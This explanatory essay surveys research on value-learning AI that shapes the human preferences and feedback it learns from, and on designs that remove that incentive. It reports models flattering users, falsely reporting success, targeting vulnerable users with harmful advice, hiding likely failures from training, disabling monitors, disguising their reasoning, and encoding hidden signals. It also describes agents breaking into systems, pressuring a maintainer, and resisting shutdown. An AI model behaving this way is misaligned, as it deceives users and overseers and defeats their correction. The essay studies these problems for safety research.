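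Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and question whether people have finished preferences to weigh. They review evidence that people build preferences as they go along. For example, people come to like an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong view beforehand. Asking questions makes a value learner seem safe, but it can therefore change the preferences the learner is trying to discover. If an assistant asks someone to choose between two careers, that person may form a preference they didn't have before.

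Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how AI systems affect people's values over time. They say changes should, among other things, be based on good evidence, protected against manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These criteria can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because they consider how a change came about. If the theories are false, Bob's new values rest on bad evidence, while Diana's may rest on a true belief about how exercise makes her feel. Endorsement on reflection is harder to apply, since a person's earlier and later selves might both reflect and still disagree.

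Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any formal statement of human values fails once it stops updating, and counts assistance games among the approaches at risk. Updating alone wouldn't protect Bob, because a system that kept revising its model of his values would update to match his new beliefs. In Spizzirri's example of consent, an assistant always asks before acting, but over time it builds so much trust that people agree to things they would once have refused. It can build that trust simply because trusting users are easier to assist.

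### Changing people without aiming to

Writers on the alignment forums have argued over whether an AI could change a human's preferences while remaining open to correction. The post *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* describes a hypothetical system that obeys every order but shapes the preferences behind them, and so "curates what it gets told."

An AI could also change people's preferences gradually, without scheming. It could be open about its aims, accept every correction and make only suggestions that people are glad to take, and each suggestion would still slightly change the person who judges the next one. If each moved them one percent of the remaining distance towards some other outlook, a hundred suggestions would take them 63 percent of the way, a change they might have refused to make all at once.

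The opposing view is that this description conflates two cases. If the AI picks suggestions for their effect on people, it isn't open to correction in the sense that matters. If it only picks what people would most approve of now, it has no stake in what they later become. Any drift in their preferences then comes from their own failures of reflection, which new technologies and charismatic leaders would expose them to anyway.

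This reply is right that an AI that seeks only present approval gains nothing by changing people. But people still aren't safe, because they can't disapprove of effects they don't foresee, and two suggestions that please them equally now may have very different effects later. Suppose someone asks an AI to help them live longer, and it encourages them to join a church because congregations support their members. A supervisor might call this useful advice or manipulation, and the request doesn't settle which. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether people would notice such drift in their preferences and reverse it, and how much the drift matters depends on that.

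### People help each other without a theory

The dynamic-reward researchers find fault with all eight objectives but are cautiously optimistic. They point out that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to assist someone whose preferences change. Societies also hold elections, even though mathematicians have proved that no voting rule has every desirable property.

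A friend of Diana's might suggest a run, accept it if she says no and try again next week, without having to decide which Diana is the real one. But the friend has little power over her, knows her well and has to live with her reaction. Diana has other friends, who may notice if this one starts to control her. And nobody has trained the friend, over millions of conversations, to do whatever leaves people most satisfied.

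The record is more mixed where people profit from changing others, as in advertising and political campaigns. Medicine supplements good intentions with rules for informed consent, which distinguish a patient's own choice from a coerced one. An AI assistant may have more influence than a friend and fewer such checks. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, users are likely to trust a model more when it matches their values better, and the model is then likely to shape those values more.

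The comparison with friends shows that help can be acceptable without a perfect objective, but it gives less support to maximising an imperfect one. Diana's friend stops after one refusal, whereas an optimiser with a real-time objective and three steps to plan over will accept the −100 and keep nudging.

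## Do trained AI systems shape the human feedback they learn from?

Developers train deployed language models partly on human ratings, but these models aren't explicit value learners. They have no stated prior over what people want, and they don't use each rating as evidence about it. Findings about their training therefore apply to value learners only by analogy.

The analogy is closest for a learner with a bad likelihood. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) treats RLHF as a special case of assistance in which the human can only state preferences. The likelihood is usually Boltzmann rationality, and it stays fixed while training searches for high-scoring answers. The inconsistent agent in the flattery example had the same fault, because it interpreted approval using the old rates.

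Experiments on RLHF can show how easily training produces answers that improve the rating without improving the outcome. The model doesn't need to plan this, since training reinforces whatever people happened to rate well. These experiments can't show that a direct learner with a sound likelihood would misbehave.

### When raters see only part of the work

Ratings can be wrong even when the system doesn't flatter the rater, because a person who sees only part of what the system did has to guess the rest, and the rating depends on that guess. In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant tries to install graphics software while a person reads the log. The assistant can skip the installation, attempt it with normal logging, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. A log with no output from the installation can therefore mean either that the assistant skipped it or that it hid a failure.

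Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 4, a failure −6, a hidden failure −7, and skipping the installation 0. When the log is empty, a trusting rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 0.1, and a suspicious rater puts it at 0.9.

| The assistant's policy | True value | Value to the trusting rater | Value to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
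| Install with a normal log | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Install and hide errors | −1.5 | 1.65 | −1.15 |

Training on the trusting rater's judgements favours hiding errors, the worst of the three policies. With the suspicious rater, training favours a normal installation, even though skipping it would be better, because skipping leaves no output in the log and this rater takes that for a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation, where the policy gets a higher rating while making the rater overestimate it more. The second is overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. They prove that if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, at least one of these faults must appear whenever ratings favour a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one.

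In the proof, a policy's rating equals its true value plus the rater's average overestimate, minus the rater's average underestimate. The favoured policy has a higher rating than the optimal policy but a lower true value. So its overestimate must be larger than the optimal policy's, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate must be smaller, which is overjustification.

One remedy is to tell the learner what the rater can see and what the rater believes. In Lang and colleagues' four small tests, this replaced a bad policy with the optimal one in three cases, though they attributed one of those to luck. The remedy can't always work. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of ratings would reveal how much people mind the suppression. More data can't correct the learner's likelihood here either, and even a correct model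 of the rater may leave the values undetermined.

### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for such behaviour in training. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

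| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish and advise on carrying it out |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing about an error they couldn't see | Report a false success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
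| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the training method could find new behaviour only by random sampling. It also appeared in versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters. The advice setting comes closest to an agent that changes people to raise its later score, because the model influenced what users did and their experience then affected their ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

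The first runs were set up so that every user would reward bad behaviour. In a further experiment with the therapy-style chat, only some users did, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 percent of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in them while giving the others appropriate advice. The result also held when these users weren't described as gullible.

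A simple calculation shows why so small a minority is enough. Suppose the 2 percent of users who are vulnerable rate a harmful answer +1 and a careful one −1, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everyone careful answers averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that gives everyone harmful answers averages −0.96. A model that gives each group the answers it prefers averages 1. Targeting vulnerable users adds only 0.04 to the average, but it doesn't lower the ratings from the other 98 percent, so these ratings don't push training to remove it.

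The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable:

- They mixed standard safety data into the training. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. In the therapy setting, the models did better on safety benchmarks without behaving much better towards vulnerable users.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, it stopped the false reports of success and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

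Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores matched those of the original.

It is less clear whether the models were aiming at influence. When the experimenters had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Training over as many as ten steps of conversation didn't make the behaviour noticeably worse than training over one or two. This might count against the theory that longer horizons favour influence, though Williams and colleagues attribute it to unstable training.

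The simulated users behaved as the experimenters instructed, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such answers. Paid raters should also be harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answers.

### Learning from real users' reactions

Since then, developers have published results from live products. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to be helpful, safe and likely to earn heart reactions, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. They compared three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts.

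| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues trained two versions of an AI model to earn heart reactions from users, giving hearts more weight in one version than in the other. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model. In the researchers' evaluations, helpfulness fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one.

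The model that predicted hearts did so accurately for ten earlier chatbots, which developers hadn't trained for hearts. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users actually gave. But a heart that follows an unprompted goodbye is weaker evidence of a good conversation than one that follows a natural ending. So the prediction of hearts was accurate but the interpretation of them was outdated, as in the flattery example. The chatbot also asked fewer of the questions that might have shown what users wanted.

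A model can also learn to keep its likely failures out of its training data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. At first, the developers discarded any example in which the model sent a malformed command to one of its tools. The model learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, attempting a task with a 0.2 chance of success is worth −0.6 on average, while a discarded example is worth 0. The developers removed this advantage by counting broken commands as failures.

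Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The questions helped it by avoiding a judgement, whether or not the answers were useful, though to an observer they might have looked like the caution that a value learner is supposed to show. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. In both cases, the system gained by controlling which evidence reached its training, much like the gridworld agent that scored more by never asking its parents.

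The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, but it didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

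User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Users' responses therefore affected the world directly, whereas the direct-learning result assumes that they don't.

OpenAI said in its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That could discourage answers that people enjoy but later regret, just as a longer horizon discouraged clickbait. It wouldn't protect someone like Bob, the converted conspiracy theorist, who remains satisfied with how he has changed.

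Predicted approval can rise without a matching response from people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of Meta's chatbots for social conversation. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7 percent on internal ones. In a live test, the number of people engaging barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Training had exploited errors in the reward model without pleasing more people. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model preference rate above 65 percent as a warning.

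Most of their other releases did affect users. Seven of the eight versions they deployed after the public launch increased engagement, by as much as 19.4 percent per active user. The developers wanted to change users' behaviour in this way, so the chatbot could meet their objective by influencing users and didn't have to tamper with anything.

### Do people prefer answers that weaken their judgement?

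These product results do not show whether the same answer can both distort a person's judgement and earn a better rating. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

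They then ran two randomised experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined being a person in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or a more critical one. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the other | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
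| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The experimenters assigned the chatbots at random, so the differences are good evidence that flattery caused both the change in judgement and the higher ratings. If a value learner later asked these people whether they wanted help writing an apology, a refusal would partly reflect the earlier flattery, and a learner that took it as independent evidence would be learning from its own influence. But the experimenters measured opinions straight after the exchange, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

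Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. They used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations for exchanges that might give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

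To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. Many of these users expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had written and deciding it didn't sound like them.

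Ratings can therefore reflect harm only if people notice it before they rate. The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would pass this preference on. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting this way didn't substantially change the share of problem answers. So training on human preferences doesn't inevitably magnify what users reward, but this preference model didn't correct the problem.

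### Agents outside the chat window

Two incidents in 2026 involved agents that could do more than answer a user. In the first, OpenAI agents broke into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. In October, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model in one of its tests had used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

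The two incidents show that some trained agents will seek information about their scores, or put pressure on people, without permission. They don't show how a value learner would behave. Finding out how a test is scored could help an agent either do what its designers want or exploit the scoring, and these agents weren't treating people's answers as evidence about an unknown reward function. The software maintainer wasn't teaching the other model its goal, so that model was trying to get past a person, not to change a correction.

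The trained systems closest to the theory solve assistance games. One example is the Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues, which learned with a simulated person whose behaviour combined planning with imitation of five human players. With the assistant's help, the simulated person needed about 179 building actions per house instead of 245, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house itself. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone.

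These results measure how much the assistant helps the player. Laidlaw and colleagues' main experiments don't test whether it also influenced the player by provoking informative actions, hiding anything or preventing corrections. The game also gives the assistant little opportunity for some of these. The plan for the house is fixed from the start, and the score depends on how closely the blocks match it, so the assistant can't gain by changing what the player wants or by winning praise. It could still gain by obstructing a player whose actions it expected to be mistakes.

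A test might find no influence because the AI failed to learn it during training. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed or broke were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The simulated person needed 203 actions with this assistant and 200 without it. The assistant had a clear incentive to help but didn't learn to, and it could fail to learn to influence the person in the same way, even with an incentive to do so.

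Their more successful method trains separate predictions of the person's next action and of the plan for the house, and the two need not agree exactly. In simulation, the trainers know the true plan and can correct both predictions. If the assistant worked with a real person whose goal nobody had written down, experience could directly correct only the prediction of actions. The assistant could then end up with two conflicting models of the human, like the agent in Taylor's heroin example.

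## Which designs remove the incentive, and what do they cost?

An agent has an incentive to influence people only if doing so raises its score. A designer can remove that incentive by changing what the score counts, how far ahead the agent plans, or which of its actions people judge. The agent can still influence people without the incentive. Most of these designs also give up some useful work or miss some genuine corrections.

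### What the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain one design with an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what the envelope says. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. A third instruction is to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still slip in its own message, but doing so would not change its goal or help it learn what the person would have written.

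This is counterfactual learning. The designer picks a fixed, harmless policy π, such as staying idle, and defines the agent's goal as whatever the learning process would have concluded under that policy:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

As before, ρ is the original learning process and μ the environment. The sum runs over the histories h that the harmless policy could produce. The agent's actual actions do not appear on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable even if ρ was riggable. The comparison agent in the gridworld with two parents worked this way.

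In the example with rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues choose a harmless policy of walking to the user and staying there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that, under that policy, the user would have set the board to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The agent only has to predict what the user would do, so unlike a direct learner, it doesn't need a likelihood that links corrections to hidden values. It can learn to predict this by watching the user, as long as the user would react the same way in the imagined situation as in the real one.

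The drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. Suppose an engineer working without the agent would have asked for a bridge at site A. The agent surveys site A and finds the ground unstable, so the engineer now asks for site B. The agent still builds at A. It would do better if the engineer's hypothetical request described an outcome, such as a bridge that stands for a century, because the agent could then use the survey to choose the site. A designer could also include the survey in the harmless policy, but would have to think of it beforehand.

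Counterfactual learning also does not solve the shutdown problem. The hypothetical request stays the same whatever the real engineer does, so an agent that is sure of the request has the same reason as the coffee robot to disable its off switch.

### Judging plans by the present objective

Another design lets people revise the objective but has the agent judge every plan by its current objective. The agent gains nothing by flipping the diamond setting to +1, because it would still score diamonds by the old setting. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

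Whether the agent accepts correction depends on how it plans. The board's initial settings reward rocks, so two rocks in the goal area are worth 2 per step. If the user corrects the settings, the agent will later remove the rocks and push in the diamond, which is worth −1 under the initial settings. By those settings, an agent that foresees this change in its behaviour loses 3 per step by meeting the user, so it goes around the user, protects its mistaken objective and gathers rocks.

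The agent can instead plan as if it will always keep its present objective, even though it won't. It then has no reason to avoid the user. In the example, it walks past the user, is corrected, and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues credit this idea to Orseau and Armstrong, who used it in 2016 to make agents safe to interrupt. It is one of the indifference methods, which try to make an agent neither favour nor oppose a change. Another gives the agent extra reward exactly equal to what the change would take away, but in Carey's shutdown example, a small benefit from bypassing the switch can upset that balance.

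An indifferent agent also has no reason to seek a correction. If the user stood two squares off the shortest route, this agent would never visit the user, whereas a direct learner would go there first. The indifferent agent also doesn't prepare for a change of objective. If breaking the diamond would clear a quicker path to the rocks, it would break the diamond, no matter how likely the user was to ask for diamonds soon.

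As with direct learning, the guarantee can fail if the objective directly affects the world or counts towards the reward. For example, if other people can read the agent's objective, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The training algorithm may determine which kind of agent a developer gets. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available next, while SARSA, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next. SARSA can therefore learn that a correction leads to behaviour the present objective scores badly. According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest that agents trained with some versions of SARSA plan for such changes, and that Q-learning agents may ignore them. But Q-learning is not a sufficient safeguard. The agents in the parents gridworld used it and still avoided asking, because their score switched to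 whichever goal they adopted.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would learn through an uninfluenceable process but plan as if nobody will alter that process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with a rule that always returns the present objective, and the agent would have no reason to interfere. This eases the earlier dilemma, in which a learning process that could be repaired could also be rigged. But the agent would also have no reason to help anyone notice that the process needs repair.

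### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Training can also remove an incentive. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the system draw two actions independently from the same policy. The system carries out one action, asks a person to rate the other, and trains only on that rating.

Suppose a system works half the time and tampers half the time. Working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering also adds 10 to the next rating, whether that rating is for working or tampering.

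| Action that the person rates | Ordinary training | Decoupled, if the system worked | Decoupled, if it tampered | Decoupled, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Ordinary training collects feedback on the action the system has just taken, so tampering scores 9 higher than work. Under decoupled approval, both actions get the bonus equally often, so work scores 1 higher, which is the true difference. This result doesn't depend on how often the system tampers.

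The argument assumes that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions specifically raise their own ratings. Showing Bob conspiracy theories is such an action. Suppose that ordinary Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist as soon as the system shows him the theories, and that he rates an action after the system has acted. If the system shows him the theories with probability p, his average rating is 200p − 100 for showing them and 10 − 110p for doing nothing. If p is below about 35 percent, training pushes the system towards leaving Bob alone, but above that it pushes the system towards converting him, even with decoupled questions.

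Uesato and colleagues suspect their method may still work when such actions are rare enough, as they are in the lower range here. The method is also harder for the person, who has to judge the long-term effects of actions that nobody has taken.

They tested it in a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, had built so that agents could physically interfere with their own feedback. Each rating is stored as the distance between two blocks, which an agent can push or throw. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

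| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (two algorithms) | 26%, 18% | 9.5, 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (the same two) | 12%, 6% | 11.9, 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from feedback that the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

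The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 percent probably reflects accidental bumps. One of the decoupled agents matched it. But most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from using approval and looking only one step ahead, before any decoupling. The detector failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

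These results are from 2020 and are averaged over two training runs. The approval came from a neural network that had learned the true score, so there was no person for the agents to persuade.

### One step of planning, with a far-sighted judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rely on the short horizon itself. A system that considers only its immediate reward can't learn a plan whose payoff comes later, but it also can't learn to do anything useful that takes time. They therefore add the overseer's estimate of how much each action will help in future. The system maximises

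(immediate reward) + (overseer's approval)

for the present step alone. The foresight comes from the overseer.

In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An ordinary agent with a long enough horizon learns to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. An agent trained one step at a time doesn't learn this, because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and an overseer sees no use in it.

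Another experiment has a language model write tests for a program and then write the program. The first reward depends on whether the tests are correct and the second on whether the program passes them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to get. With one-step training and the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate set of thorough ones.

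In a third experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality and then use the summary to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to decide. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. Training one step at a time gave the model no incentive to encode nationality in the summary.

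The signal came back when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish each task. The overseer therefore has to judge a plan by how good it looks beforehand, which limits the system to strategies that the overseer can recognise as good. Their example of the loss is the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a move that top players first took for a blunder. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks too limited to justify the loss.

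Such training would remove a value learner's reason to disable an off switch today to be free tomorrow, unless the overseer approved of disabling it. It wouldn't remove the reason to flatter the overseer, because the system still gains by making the overseer think an action will turn out well, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state. Flattery can do that in the same step as the proposal, so designers need another method to prevent it.

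### Leaving one route out of the score

Sometimes a designer knows which part of the world the agent should not use as a tool, such as a person's political beliefs, but can't say what that part should be like. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part delicate. They score an action only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate part, by calculating the result as if that part had developed as it would have under some default action.

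Their example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still there, finds it blocked and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short path. The agent therefore responds to changes in the delicate part but gains nothing by causing them.

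If Bob's opinions are the delicate part and doing nothing is the default, the system scores everything by the opinions Bob would have kept without it, so it has no reason to convert him. This is the natural-shifts objective, so the system would still make Derek an unhappy poet.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a person's judgement also removes its incentive to improve that judgement. For the person who wrongly stops a fifth of good plans, a clear explanation raised the value of deferring from 4.8 to 6. If the designer treats the person's judgement as delicate, the agent calculates the same value with and without the explanation. It then has no reason to mislead the person, but it also won't explain the plan if doing so takes any effort.

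Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that counterfactual learning, judging plans by the present objective, and decoupled approval all fit this pattern. Some of these methods assume the delicate part takes the value it would have had under another policy, and others hold it at its present value. Experiments alone usually can't measure an effect that runs along only some routes over several steps, so the designer needs a good simulator or further assumptions.

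An agent with no incentive to influence people can still change them. In a simulation of a recommender, users grew more interested in any topic they saw. Taking users' preferences out of the recommender's score slowed but didn't stop their drift, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. The method is safe only if the delicate part, here the users' preferences, can withstand unintended influence.

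### Accepting corrections whatever the goal

All these designs still need a good source of information about what people want. Some researchers try to secure correction separately, so that it works even if the agent has the wrong goal and is certain of it. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal and changes how the agent scores its actions. First, the agent gets a free option to refuse updates, including shutdown. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing them in other ways. Next, each action earns what it would have been worth if the agent had refused, whether or not it does refuse. Accepting earns a small bonus, δ:

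new reward = (value of the action with updates refused) + δ if the agent accepts updates

The agent collects this reward when it chooses the action and doesn't look further ahead. Suppose it can earn 10 points by reaching a target, but the direct route has a 0.5 chance of triggering a shutdown request. A detour to a button that blocks these requests loses 1 point, and δ is 0.1.

| Behaviour | Original goal | Transformed goal |
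|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformation changes the agent's best choice from refusing shutdown to accepting it, and the agent still takes the direct route. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, the transformation loses no performance before an update request arrives. It works for goals that place no value on the agent's own objective. Simply rewarding updates did worse. In one of Hudson's experiments, an agent with a large reward for updates passed over ripe fruit to pick fruit that would trigger a correction.

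Talking someone out of a shutdown request, like pressing the button, takes effort and gains the agent nothing, because it could have refused the request without effort. If persuasion also took no effort, the agent would be indifferent, so Hudson advises making the channel for updates take at least a little effort to disrupt. But the agent still gains from influence that serves its original goal in other ways. A recommender rewarded for Bob's clicks would still convert him, and would then accept a correction if anyone sent one. Hudson relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to send it.

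An experiment with language models shows the same division. Hudson gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. When a prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 percent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to 0.1 percent. They still cheated in 92 percent of cases. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it shows that the models could follow a description of the goal, but it doesn't show what training on that goal would produce.

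*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead ranks five objectives: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on deference. Suppose deference has a weight of 50 and the task has a weight of 1. Deferring scores +1 on the first objective and acting at once scores −1, so deferring leads by 100 after weighting. The robot that was 95 percent sure of its plan would lose only 0.45 on the task by deferring, so it defers.

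The design also defers to poor judges, such as a toddler in a self-driving car. Nayebi proves that an agent can be open to correction without being beneficial, or the reverse. To guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average, the design also needs Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions to hold.

The truthfulness objective stops the agent from lying to get a plan approved or to talk the human into a shutdown. It requires each sentence to be true but lets the agent choose which true sentences to say. The task score still depends on whether the human approves, so an agent with a faulty task objective has a reason to mention only what favours its plan.

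Elliott Thornley explains why it is hard to remove this kind of interest in the human's decision. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise his work, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other.

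Thornley proposes making the agent's preferences incomplete. According to Hudson, the agent compares only histories of the same length. It might prefer finishing ten reports before a shutdown at noon to finishing five, but have no preference between five reports by noon and fifty by midnight. It therefore won't sacrifice anything to postpone the shutdown, and has no reason to spend effort persuading anyone to wait. It could still gain by influencing people in ways that improve its results before noon. Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance, and that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

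Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. If the person says "shut down", no amount of work makes up for disobeying, and if the person says "stay on", the agent should stay on. This settles what the agent does after it hears the instruction. Before then, the agent can expect to obey whichever instruction it gets, so it may prefer the one that is better for the task. That is "stay on", so the agent would have a reason to encourage that answer unless the designer also stops it from comparing the two situations.

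### An AI with the goal of being shut down

Conitzer discusses the opposite approach, making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any dangerous ability can break out of it and reach an off switch. An AI without such abilities can't reach the switch, so it does the useful work instead.

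This removes the AI's reason to resist shutdown but gives it a reason to seek shutdown. An AI that can't open the inner sandbox may gain by alarming people until they switch it off. Conitzer wants to use such influence as a safety device. For example, the designers could set up a website that shuts the AI down when visited. An AI able to manipulate people could presumably get someone to visit it, so the AI would be shut down before it did anything worse. The designers could also add puzzles about other people's thoughts. Solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person and would open the inner sandbox directly.

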